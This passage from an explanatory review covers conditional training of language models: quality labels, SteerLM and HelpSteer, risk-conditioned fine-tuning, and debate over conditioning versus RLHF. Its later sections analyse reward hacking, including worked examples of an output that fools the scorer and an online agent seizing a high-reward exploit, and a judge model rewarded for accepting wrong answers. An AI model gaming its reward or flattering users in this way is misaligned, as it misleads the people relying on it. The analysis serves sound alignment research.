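If users only ever request good text, a developer could simply delete the bad text from the training data. This filtering was a strong alternative, producing the fewest style violations in Python and ranking first or second on every task. But it hurt general ability. On the personal information and Python tasks, the filtered models diverged further from the reference model than models trained with any other method.

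The experiment doesn't isolate the value of the bad text, because filtering removed whole documents while conditional training labelled single sentences. If one sentence on a twenty-sentence page has a toxicity probability of 0.9 and the others are near zero, the page's average is about 0.045. That is far above the 0.00078 that Korbak and colleagues seem to have allowed a document, so the filter would delete the whole page. Conditional training would keep it and mark one sentence as bad. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the nineteen clean sentences. A fairer test would remove only the bad sentences from the training loss, but none of the five objectives does this.

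Quark's ablation comes closer, since it uses or discards texts of the same kind. Training on the best quantile alone lowered toxicity from 0.194 to 0.115, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the text became much less varied. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of texts. Including the lower quantiles thus helped preserve fluency and variety but left toxicity somewhat higher. This fits the pattern in the game experiments, where imitating only the best episodes failed when data were scarce.

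At a larger scale, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that deleting harmful text from the training data could make a model less safe. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. The others were also trained at some stage on harmful material that the researchers had rewritten with an explanation of the danger, turned into a refused request, or marked with a warning tag. Immediately after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful request.

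That model also answered 6.0 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 12.7 per cent for the model trained on the treated material from the start. Sam and colleagues credit the general improvement in ability to the quality of the rewritten text. The tags were combined with rewriting and refusals, so the result supports teaching a model about harmful material in some form, but it is weak evidence of what a label alone contributes.

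*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) also weakens the case for deleting low-quality text. With enough computation, models trained on the whole unfiltered pool without any labels outperformed those trained on filtered versions. If large models can learn from poor text without labels, the main benefit of a label is control over what the model writes.

### Quality labels in larger models

The largest test so far is *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA. A language model grades each document from 1 to 5 for style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, then gives an overall grade and a short critique. The method places either a label, from "low" to "high", or the critique before the document. The aim, unlike in the 2023 experiments, is to make the trained model more capable.

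Cui and colleagues trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch and labelled only the documents in two collections of mathematics and code. It averaged 48.7 over eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training on the same mixture, and most of the improvement came in mathematics and code. When they continued training an existing checkpoint, labelling let them match ordinary training using up to 2.8 times less computation, including the computation used for grading. Without a label in the prompt, a model trained with labels did about as well as an ordinary one, so the improvement depended on prompting with a high-quality label.

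They also continued training a model with 12 billion parameters that had already processed 12 or 18 trillion tokens. The first two benchmarks test mathematics and the last two test programming:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 trillion tokens | 82.9 | 56.7 | 43.8 | 49.1 |
| Then ordinary training | 77.9 | 60.0 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| Then labelled training | 84.2 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
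| 18 trillion tokens | 92.1 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 |
| Then ordinary training | 78.3 | 66.1 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Then labelled training | 87.5 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 55.3 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the method still works late in training, and labelled training did beat ordinary training in seven of the eight comparisons. After 18 trillion tokens, however, the extra mathematics training made the model worse at mathematics with or without labels, though less so with them. The labelled model scored higher than its starting checkpoint only on HumanEval.

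The evaluation procedure also makes these figures harder to interpret. For the critique experiments, Cui and colleagues tried up to 50 critiques in front of the benchmark questions and used the one that worked best. They fairly did the same for the ordinary model, but choosing the best critique had a large effect by itself. On a general mixture of data, it raised the ordinary model's average from 46.8 to 49.6 and its MATH score from 39.6 to 48.7, although that model had never trained on critiques. The critique-trained model still averaged 55.7. A user without a benchmark to test against would have to guess which critique works best.

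Labels helped less in fine-tuning, where the developer puts them in the system message, an instruction that precedes the conversation. Average scores rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three datasets. Cui and colleagues attribute the small effect to earlier filtering, which had made the data fairly uniform. On one dataset, individual grades were bunching together, so they had the grader compare documents in pairs, and the improvement grew from 1.7 to 2.4 points.

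Results from other pretraining studies differ on how detailed a label must be. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with fine-grained quality scores placed before each document matched the performance of one trained normally on 100 billion. Coarse scores in the same position made no noticeable difference. Cui and colleagues' five-level label is also coarse, but it helped. This may be because they focused on mathematics and code, since they found the grades noisier and less useful for general web text.

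Labels that describe a text's source can also work. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports up to 33 per cent faster pretraining when each document's web address is placed before it. The final stage of training omits the addresses so that the model also works without them. The developers of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large openly released model, label training text with its type, language, domain and source. These labels describe where a text comes from, so they give a user only indirect control over quality.

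Training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring a text's properties from the text itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied artificial languages whose hidden properties the researchers could set exactly. With short prompts, models trained with labels were worse at inferring those properties than models trained without labels. With long prompts, the models trained with labels inferred them equally well and performed better on the tasks. The label reveals the properties during training, so the model gets less practice at inferring them from the text. Similarly, the robot policies in the previous section neglected the return because the robot's speed already indicated it.

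### How much of the 2023 result has held

There is less evidence on harmful text at larger scale. Korbak and colleagues mention that PaLM 2, a large Google model from 2023, got good results on toxicity with labels on only part of its pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a different kind of label, a warning tag scattered across 5 per cent of positions in unsafe passages and absent from safe ones.

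The model learns to predict the tag, so a developer can use it to detect trouble during generation. In Sam and colleagues' version, the program keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. Conditional training has the model generate text that fits a "good" label, whereas the tag method estimates p(label | situation, action), the second factor in the identity, and uses it to reject candidates.

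Sam and colleagues' results only partly support the advice to introduce feedback from the beginning. With this tag-based search, models were safest when the treated harmful material was present from the start. With ordinary sampling, the safest models right after pretraining had spent the first 20 or 60 per cent of their training on safe text alone. The 20 per cent models were also the safest under ordinary sampling after further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems. Because the first phase used only safe text, the experiment doesn't support pretraining on everything and correcting the model later.

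Models with up to 12 billion parameters have therefore trained on labelled text of mixed quality and still performed well. The comparison with later fine-tuning has weaker support, because none of these larger studies repeats it with the "good" and "bad" tokens or includes modern reinforcement learning.

### Whether a middle label produces middling text

Most of this work tests whether asking for the best label gives good text. Korbak and colleagues used only two labels, "good" and "bad", and generated their test samples only under "good", so their results can't show how much worse the text gets under "bad".

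Quark provides some evidence about the intermediate labels. At every stage of training, toxicity fell steadily across the five tokens from worst to best. But toxicity under every token also fell as training went on. The third token therefore corresponds to text near the middle of the current pool, and how toxic that text is depends on when training stops. The ordering also doesn't establish return alignment, which would require comparing the toxicity of text generated under each token with that of the training texts labeled with it. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the tokens for the worst quantiles before releasing a model, so that users can't request toxic text.

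Cui and colleagues report that performance on code did not rise steadily with the quality label. They suspect that their grader, which used criteria written for general prose, gave high grades to conventional, well-laid-out code whether or not it was good. A model that follows such a label exactly can still write worse programs at "high" than at a lower setting.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds a similar problem in the classifiers that developers use to filter web text. When the researchers lowered quality by shuffling the words in a growing share of documents, training on better data gave larger improvements, as it should with a true quality scale. This pattern disappeared when they sorted real documents by classifier score. Labels based on such scores may separate very poor text from the rest, but text labeled "high" is not necessarily more useful than text labeled "medium".

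## Several scores at once: SteerLM and attribute-conditioned fine-tuning

A single quality score combines everything the grader noticed, so a user can't use it to ask for an answer that is accurate but short. Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning gives each training response a separate score for each quality and lets the user set each score separately. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a version called SteerLM at NVIDIA as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

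### From human scores to a labelled dataset

SteerLM has four stages.

1. Human annotators score a set of responses on several attributes. A language model, the attribute predictor, learns to predict those scores from the prompt and the response.
2. The predictor scores the responses in the training data, including datasets that have no human scores.
3. Another copy of the base model trains on the responses with their scores in its input, using the ordinary prediction loss.
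4. The trained model writes new responses under labels that request the highest quality. The predictor scores what the model actually wrote, and the model trains again on these responses under the predicted scores.

After training, the user sets the scores in the prompt. Dong and colleagues wrote them as plain text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". *Steerable by Design* (2026) still uses a similar list of attributes and levels as a baseline.

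The original attributes came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations scored by volunteers, and included creativity and humour. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, found that these explained little of what makes a response helpful. They hired about 200 annotators to score 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- **Helpfulness** is how useful the response is overall.
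- **Correctness** means that the facts are right and nothing the prompt required is missing.
- **Coherence** means that the response is clear and consistent with itself.
- **Complexity** is how much education a reader would need to follow the language.
- **Verbosity** is how long and detailed the response is, relative to what the prompt calls for.

One example in the annotators' guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One response just copies the passage's opening sentence. Another covers the risk to the eyes and explains in two sentences why screens emit so much blue light.

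| Attribute | Copied sentence | Proper summary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0 | 4 |
| Correctness | 1 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 3 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 2 |

In SteerLM's notation, the label for the summary is "helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:3,verbosity:2". The copied sentence is also a usable training example, because it shows the model a perfectly coherent but completely unhelpful response.

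### The results of 2023

Dong and colleagues measured how much the labels improved a model with 43 billion parameters. GPT-4 graded its answers to 80 prompts, and they expressed the total as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's. Fine-tuning on Open Assistant without labels reached 79.7 per cent, and adding the human scores as labels raised this to 96.2. Replacing the human scores with the predictor's scores raised it to 102.7, probably because a single predictor is more consistent than a crowd of volunteers. Extra data and the fourth stage together added only 1.5 points.

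They credit the improvement partly to learning from poor responses as well as good ones, but their own results give this limited support. When they trained on just the 3,400 responses with the top human quality score, the model reached 98.1 per cent, slightly more than with the whole labelled collection. Similarly, imitating the best episodes had matched return conditioning in the robot experiments.

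For the HelpSteer experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on the Open Assistant responses, using labels from a predictor trained on both datasets. They left out the fourth stage because it had helped little. Their main test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10. They compared their method with others, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

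| Method | MT-Bench | Compute, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without labels | 6.29 | 1,024 |
| DPO on Open Assistant | 6.98 | 1,024 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 2,048 |
| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 7,168 |
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 1,536 |

HH-RLHF is an older public set of human comparisons between responses. SteerLM beat the RLHF model with less than a quarter of the computation. It also beat the score of 6.86 achieved by Llama 2 70B Chat, Meta's RLHF version of the same base model. Twelve volunteers ranked answers without knowing which model had written them. They preferred SteerLM's answers to Llama 2 Chat's in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, and to the RLHF model's in 62.9 per cent.

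Only SteerLM used the new HelpSteer scores, so the table compares data as well as methods. When Wang and colleagues removed those five scores and kept the Open Assistant ones, SteerLM's MT-Bench result fell to 6.90, below RLHF and close to both DPO models. So the better labels seem to account for SteerLM's lead. Length may also have contributed, since GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher scores, and SteerLM's answers averaged 1,193 characters to the RLHF model's 832. But Llama 2 Chat wrote even longer answers and scored lower.

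### How far each score controls the text

MT-Bench measures the quality of answers at one setting, not whether a user can steer the model. The evidence for steering varies by attribute. Raising the verbosity score lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity score moved the estimated reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1, although the annotators' scale runs from language a child can follow to the language of an expert. The estimate is based on word and sentence length, so it may miss some increase in technical content.

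Dong and colleagues found a similarly narrow range for toxicity. On 100 prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, requested toxicity levels of 0, 3, 6 and 9 gave average toxicity scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104. The scores rose with the requested level, but even the highest setting produced mostly inoffensive text. Humour changed more abruptly. When asked for a joke, the model told one at a humour score of 9 but said it didn't know any at 6 or below.

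The training doesn't prevent this kind of weak response, because a model can often predict the recorded text without using the scores, just as the robot policies didn't use their target returns. The fourth stage doesn't penalise a missed request either, because it uses hindsight labelling.

### SteerLM 2.0

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, acknowledge that the original method does not explicitly enforce the requested attributes. Their replacement, SteerLM 2.0, first works out which responses an ideal model would give:

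P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response and a is the requested list of scores. This is the identity for conditioned models again. The factor P(y | x) comes from a model fine-tuned without labels. The factor P(a | x, y) comes from the predictor, which gives one number per attribute. A Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1, spreads that number into a probability for each possible score.

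Training then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D_KL( P(y | a, x) ‖ Q(y | a, x) ),

where Q is the model in training. Nobody can add this up over all possible responses, so the program samples ten per prompt from the original SteerLM model, Q′, and gives each one the weight

wᵢ = P(a | x, yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) ÷ Q′(yᵢ | a, x).

Dividing by Q′ corrects for responses that the original model produces too often. The program rescales the weights to add up to one, which gives each response a target share. It then calculates the share that Q currently gives each response, starting from the ratio Q ÷ Q′. Training raises the probability of responses below their target share and lowers it for those above.

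Here is an invented case with three responses, all equally probable under both the unlabelled model and the original SteerLM model:

| Response | Chance of the requested scores | Target share | Starting share | Initial push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | +0.27 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | −0.23 |

The pushes shrink to zero as the model's shares approach the target. The original method has no equivalent of the negative push on C.

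The factor P(y | x) also keeps the target distribution close to ordinary text, which SteerLM's original loss does not do explicitly. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity. That version differed from the original method, which trains mainly on existing responses, so the result is weak evidence against SteerLM itself.

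Wang and colleagues compared SteerLM 2.0 with DPO and PPO, using Llama 3 70B and 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations. They collected new human scores for 21,362 responses, with at least three annotators for each, and trained the predictor on those scores. TruthfulQA tests whether a model favours true answers over common falsehoods. AlpacaEval and Arena Hard are further tests of helpfulness.

| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
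|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without labels | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 came first on MT-Bench, but on the other three tests it scored below the model trained without labels. Its lead was small, and the researchers had also used MT-Bench to choose which checkpoints to keep. They suggest that comparing ten similar responses to one prompt teaches the model to satisfy several requirements at once, which is often needed on MT-Bench.

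None of these tests measures whether the responses earn the requested scores. Wang and colleagues also sampled responses for only one combination of scores, although they note that the theory requires many. The divergence loss therefore trained the model to meet one standard request. It may have improved control at other settings, but the comparison gives no evidence of that.

Labels helped more when the training data varied in quality. The original SteerLM raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44 on the uneven Open Assistant responses, but only from 7.96 to 8.17 on the synthetic conversations, which were written mostly by a strong model. Cui and colleagues had also attributed the small benefit of labels in fine-tuning to uniform data.

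### Requesting a rare combination

Separate scores let a user request combinations that the data hardly contain. Suppose 30 per cent of 10,000 responses have the highest helpfulness score and 5 per cent have the lowest verbosity score. If the two scores were unrelated, 150 responses would have both. If only a tenth of the tersest responses were fully helpful, there would be 50, and most of those would probably answer questions that need only a word or two, since the HelpSteer guidelines count a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question as succinct. A user who asks for an explanation of vaccines at helpfulness 4 and verbosity 0 may be requesting something with no close example in the data. The model might then give a good long answer or a poor short one, and the identity doesn't determine which.

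Strongly correlated attributes can also be harder to control separately. In the HelpSteer2 data, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so few responses are correct but unhelpful. Because each score can be largely predicted from the other, a model can predict the recorded responses well while using only one of the scores. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so it should be easier to control on its own.

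SteerLM 2.0 can't fully fix this. Its weights always add up to one, so if all ten sampled responses match the request poorly, training still promotes the best of them. It also can't promote a response the original model never samples. The steering experiments in *HELPSTEER* changed verbosity and complexity one at a time, so they don't measure the problem.

In practice, the researchers avoided unusual combinations of scores or adjusted them by trial. For the fourth stage of SteerLM, Dong and colleagues listed the combinations that occurred in the labelled data, kept those with the highest quality, and sampled from them at random. In the HelpSteer experiments, Wang and colleagues set all five scores to 4 for testing. This combination was unusual, since a complexity of 4 is about three standard deviations above the average in the HelpSteer data. It may have worked because the responses in that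 data were short, averaging about 500 characters, and pushing the model towards more detail improved its responses.

The HelpSteer2 responses were three times as long. Wang and colleagues kept helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4, but found that complexity and verbosity worked better at 2, close to the averages of 1.7 and 2.0 in the new data. The same score stands for a different kind of answer when the training data change, so a developer has to choose the scores again for each model.

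### A label for how cautious to be

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, condition a model on a risk level, α, between 0 and 1. It sets the fraction of the model's responses, starting from the worst, that training counts. When α is 0.1, only the worst tenth counts, and when α is 1, all responses count equally, as in ordinary RLHF. The average reward over the counted responses is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance.

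Suppose two policies each write ten responses to the same prompt. Policy A earns a reward of 10 on nine of them and −20 on the last, while policy B earns 6 every time.

| Risk level | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 7 | 6 |
| α = 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| α = 0.1 | −20 | 6 |

A model that obeys the label would behave like A at α = 1 and like B at the lower levels.

Hindsight labelling doesn't work here, because one response has no risk level of its own. CVaR belongs to the whole spread of responses that a policy might give. Liu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. In each round, the program draws prompts and risk levels at random, the model writes several responses for each pair, and the update raises

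η − (1/α) × average of max(η − G, 0).

G is the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model, and η is a threshold predicted by a second network. At the best value of η, this expression equals the CVaR. The second term applies only to responses whose G is below η, and a smaller α gives their shortfall more weight.

### Prompt, output layer or attention

Liu and colleagues tested three ways of giving α to the model. The simplest writes it into the prompt, as SteerLM does with its scores. The other two change some of the network's parameters according to α:

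θ(α) = θ₀ + Σₖ mₖ(α) Δₖ.

Here θ₀ is the original parameters, the Δₖ are five learnt adjustments, and a small network calculates the mixing weights mₖ from α. In the logit version, the adjustments apply to the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into a score (a logit) for each possible next token. In the attention version, they apply to the attention layers' parameters, so α can affect how the model combines information from earlier tokens.

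Liu and colleagues trained at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. Both parameter-based versions beat the prompt version, and the attention version did slightly better than the logit version. The attention version added 1 per cent to the number of parameters and 8 per cent to training time. However, these comparisons used Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters, which may be poor at interpreting a number in its prompt. SteerLM's verbosity score was also given as plain text, and it had a large effect in a model a thousand times bigger. Liu and colleagues also trained models of 2.8 and 8 billion parameters, and report that conditioning came close to separate models at those sizes too.

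The following scores are for avoiding harmful responses on the Safe-RLHF task. Each column gives the average of the worst fraction α of scores, and higher is better. Standard deviations across training runs are mostly about 0.2.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Untrained, risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
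| One conditioned model (attention) | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| A separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One model trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |

Prompting alone did far worse than conditioning, but most of that gap is weak evidence about the label's effect, because the prompted model had not been trained to avoid harm. The comparison with separate models is more informative. A single conditioned model almost matched them at levels it had never trained on, and with it developers don't have to train and store a model for each level.

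The last row suggests that this task may not need an adjustable risk level, because a model trained only for the greatest caution did practically as well at every level. The same was true on a test of toxic language. The adjustment visibly helped only when the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. There, at α = 0.8, the conditioned model scored 0.90 and the most cautious fixed model 0.79, although results varied by 0.20 or more between runs.

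The label and the measure also change together in these scores, so we can't tell from them how much the label alone alters the text. Liu and colleagues separately fixed the measure and varied only α, and report smooth and mostly steady changes in the worst responses. To reduce dependence on the scorer used in training, they also had a different language model judge safety. On Safe-RLHF, that judge preferred the separate models to the conditioned one in 52.5 to 56.4 per cent of comparisons, so the loss in safety from sharing one model was small by that measure too.

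Like the verbosity score, α has no natural value for a given use. Liu and colleagues found no accepted procedure for choosing it, and a malicious user could raise it to make the model less careful. They recommend that developers of medical, legal or emergency applications restrict users to a tested range. Dong and colleagues had proposed a similar limit for SteerLM, whose users could otherwise request toxic or violent text.

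## The proposal to replace reward maximisation with conditioning on a high rating

Dong and colleagues offered SteerLM as a simpler substitute for RLHF. Other researchers have argued that conditioning would also be safer. The bluntest version of this argument appeared in December 2022 in a short post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The post's author admitted exaggerating in the title, but claimed that conditioning on a high rating was better than RLHF for the language models of the time.

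### The case for conditioning

In the author's terms, RLHF trains a model to steer. The model learns to prefer some texts to others and chooses its words to reach the preferred ones. A model trained on rated text instead learns to reproduce the range of things people write and the ratings they receive. Given a high rating, it continues as a highly rated writer might, and its answers vary as much as those writers' answers do.

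The author expects two benefits. First, the outputs would be more varied, which helps a user who wants to choose among several continuations. Second, a developer can request a high rating that people regularly earn. Most texts with such a rating probably deserve it, whereas a policy trained to get the highest possible score is rewarded for exploiting any flaw in the raters' judgement. Sampling from the better part of ordinary behaviour, instead of searching for the best, is known as quantilization.

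The post also lists drawbacks. A conditioned model tends to perform worse because it has to learn the whole range of text, which is a harder problem. It still exploits the raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. The author was also unsure how useful the method would be for agents that act in the world, where variety matters less.

Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, had made a related case for conditioning agents on a high reward. A program that adjusts an image to maximise a classifier's "cat" score produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator conditioned on the caption "cat" produces a normal picture, because it imitates pictures that people captioned that way. Marks hopes that an agent conditioned on a high reward would similarly imitate successful people. If nobody in its training records knocked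 over a vase, the agent probably won't either, even if the reward function ignores vases. He describes these arguments as suggestive sketches that need testing.

One reader of the December post disputed both of the benefits it claimed. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate highly rated samples, yet its answers still converged on the same few, so the reader doubted that reinforcement learning causes the loss of variety. The author replied that OpenAI's procedure might have been equivalent to reinforcement learning, but conceded that he had never seen anyone check a conditioned model for this problem.

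Lu and colleagues' ablation of Quark suggests a way to reconcile the two views. Training on only the best quantile made the text much less varied, even though the training was supervised. Imitating only highly rated text can therefore narrow a model's output without any reward maximisation, while also training on lower-rated text, labelled as such, preserves more variety. As the reader described it, text-davinci-002 resembles a model trained only on highly rated text, so it isn't a fair test of training on labelled text of all ratings.

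The reader also objected that developers don't maximise a score blindly, because they check whether the outputs merely exploit the reward model. The author agreed that his description of RLHF as seeking the highest available score was sloppy.

### Restricting the distribution or re-weighting it

Write p(y) for the probability that the original model gives output y, and r(y) for its score. Leaving aside chance in the environment, an ideal model conditioned on a score of at least t produces y with probability

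p(y) / P(r ≥ t) if r(y) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where P(r ≥ t) is the share of the original outputs that reach t. Reward maximisation with a divergence penalty of strength β has its optimum at

p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The first formula keeps every output above the bar in its original proportion, however far above the bar it is. The second excludes nothing, but each extra point of score multiplies an output's odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 0.5.

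Suppose the original model has three possible outputs: an ordinary one, a good one, and an exploit that fools the scorer.

| | Ordinary | Good | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Original model | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Conditioned on at least 8 | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Conditioned on 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Penalised, β = 3 | 45.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% |
| Penalised, β = 1 | 8.7% | 72.7% | 18.5% |
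| Penalised, β = 0.5 | 0.2% | 34.6% | 65.2% |

Asking for a rating of at least 8 gives the best result in the table, and asking for 10 gives the worst. At β = 3, the penalised method produces about as few exploits as asking for at least 8, but nearly half its outputs are ordinary.

The request for at least 8 produces fewer exploits than the penalised method because an output scoring 8 meets it as fully as one scoring 10. It does so even though it moves the model further from its original behaviour than the penalised method does at β = 1 (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.20 against 1.03, using natural logarithms). A developer can get almost the same result from a reward by capping every score at 8. The penalised method at β = 0.5 then gives 0.6 per cent ordinary outputs, 96.1 per cent good ones and 3.3 per cent exploits.

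Marks distinguishes three ways of asking an agent for a high reward: a fixed number, a percentile of the rewards seen so far, or a number drawn at random with a preference for high ones. The third is the exponential tilt that Lee and colleagues used in Atari games. Marks shows that if the preference grows as exp(reward), the resulting policy is exactly the one that maximises reward with a divergence penalty, so the equivalence also works in the other direction. In the example, a program using this rule with β = 1 would ask for a 10 18.5 per cent of the time and get an exploit each time it did. Marks is nervous about this version and prefers the percentile.

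The outcome therefore depends on the target and on how hard the method pushes towards high scores, and calling the method "conditioning" doesn't specify either. Asking for a score of at least 8 works because 8 is the highest score an honest output can get, which a developer who sees only the scores may not know. If the best honest output scored 7, the same request would return only exploits.

Setting the bar at a percentile of the original outputs gives some protection without that knowledge. If 30 per cent of the original outputs pass the bar, conditioning can make any one output at most about 3.3 times as likely. An exploit that was rare therefore stays fairly rare, but one that was already common could come to make up a large share of the outputs.

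### When the model's own attempts join the data

An agent that only imitates people can't do much better than the best of them. Marks therefore considers the online decision transformer, which first learns from recorded attempts, then acts, receives rewards, and adds its own attempts to its training data. This might close the gap with ordinary reinforcement learning, but it weakens the safety argument. After enough rounds, deceiving people or exploiting the score could look normal and successful. Marks hopes that such behaviour would appear slowly and hesitantly, giving people time to give it low ratings.

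In the comments on his post, a reader argued that a capable agent could change its behaviour at once. Suppose rewards have averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and the agent aims for about 112. Then, in one attempt, it happens to find an exploit worth 10,000. The reader expected the agent to conclude that it had badly misjudged what was possible, revise its idea of a top result, and pursue the exploit from then on.

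Marks replied that this misdescribes the training. The program, not the agent, calculates the target from stored attempts, and the agent learns to imitate past attempts that received that reward. With 10,000 stored attempts and a target in the top 5 per cent, the exploit is one of 500 examples. A policy that always used it would predict the other 499 very badly.

His argument is sound for a single round but less reassuring over repeated rounds. Suppose an ideal learner replaces all 10,000 attempts each round and the exploit always ranks in the top 5 per cent. If the agent first uses the exploit 0.2 per cent of the time, it appears in 20 of the next 10,000 attempts, which is 4 per cent of the new top 500. One round later its share is 80 per cent, and after that it fills the whole top group, so people would get only a short warning.

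Marks suggests keeping a fixed proportion of human attempts in the data, such as half. In the same calculation, this slows the exploit's growth from twentyfold to tenfold per round, so its share rises to 0.2, 2 and then 20 per cent before it takes over. Human attempts that score lower than the exploit can't keep it out of the top group. Lowering the exploit's reward would work better, and Marks also proposes ongoing human feedback to do this.

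A fixed target of 112 seems safer, because an attempt that earns 10,000 doesn't show the agent how to earn 112. The reader objected to this too, saying that an exploit might give the agent enough control to collect exactly the requested amount and stop. Marks's reply still applies at first, since the agent copies past attempts and doesn't search for the surest way to hit the target. But if ordinary attempts hit 112 one time in ten and the exploit always does, each round of training on the agent's latest attempts multiplies the exploit's odds by ten.

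Marks proposed several experiments to settle such questions. One was to see whether an online agent would find a known flaw in Qbert that gives unlimited points, and how suddenly it would start using it. Another was to optimise summaries against a fixed reward model and see how quickly the agent learnt to write summaries that scored well but people disliked.

### Targets absent from the data

The conditioning formula gives no result for a target that no recorded output reaches, but the penalised formula always gives one because it only re-weights outputs the original model can already produce. Marks notes that decision transformers have sometimes done better than their data when given a higher target, but he expects a limit to this on nearly every task. The reader who predicted a sudden change also worried that an imitator might behave erratically in unfamiliar situations, and Marks agreed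 that this remains a problem. His post offers some weak evidence that conditioned models at least fail predictably, because image generators given gibberish still draw normal-looking pictures.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, built a method that ends by giving the model a label absent from its training. Each label describes the evaluator behind the feedback, including its faults. The model is trained on feedback from several flawed evaluators, then given a description of a better evaluator than any of them.

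In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political articles written from four positions, two progressive and two conservative, each with a matching label. At test time, they used a new label, "UNBIASED". An automated judge rated 64.8 per cent of paired responses even-handed, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without labels and 49.4 per cent after training with shuffled labels. The model had scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the label reversed slightly less than half of the drop caused by the biased data. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, and the researchers treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

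The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train a model to judge whether a user's answer to a small addition problem was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for rejecting it and s for accepting it, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and the label gave the value of s. When the label was set to zero, a value never used in training, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers. Models trained without labels, or with shuffled ones, accepted about 48 per cent.

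This is a modest kind of extrapolation. Honesty already received a higher reward than agreement whenever s was below 1, so the training range included both sides of that boundary, and the new label lay further along on the honest side. It was also unreliable, since three of the nine training runs kept the original model's habit of agreeing. But it does show that conditioning and reward maximisation can work together, since the model was trained on a reward that was flawed on average, with a label indicating when it was flawed.

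### Giving the unwanted behaviour its own label

Honest successes and exploits can both earn a high score, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that explicitly asks for the exploit, then leaves it out when the model is in use. The developer hopes the model will connect the unwanted behaviour with the instruction and carry over only the useful skills.

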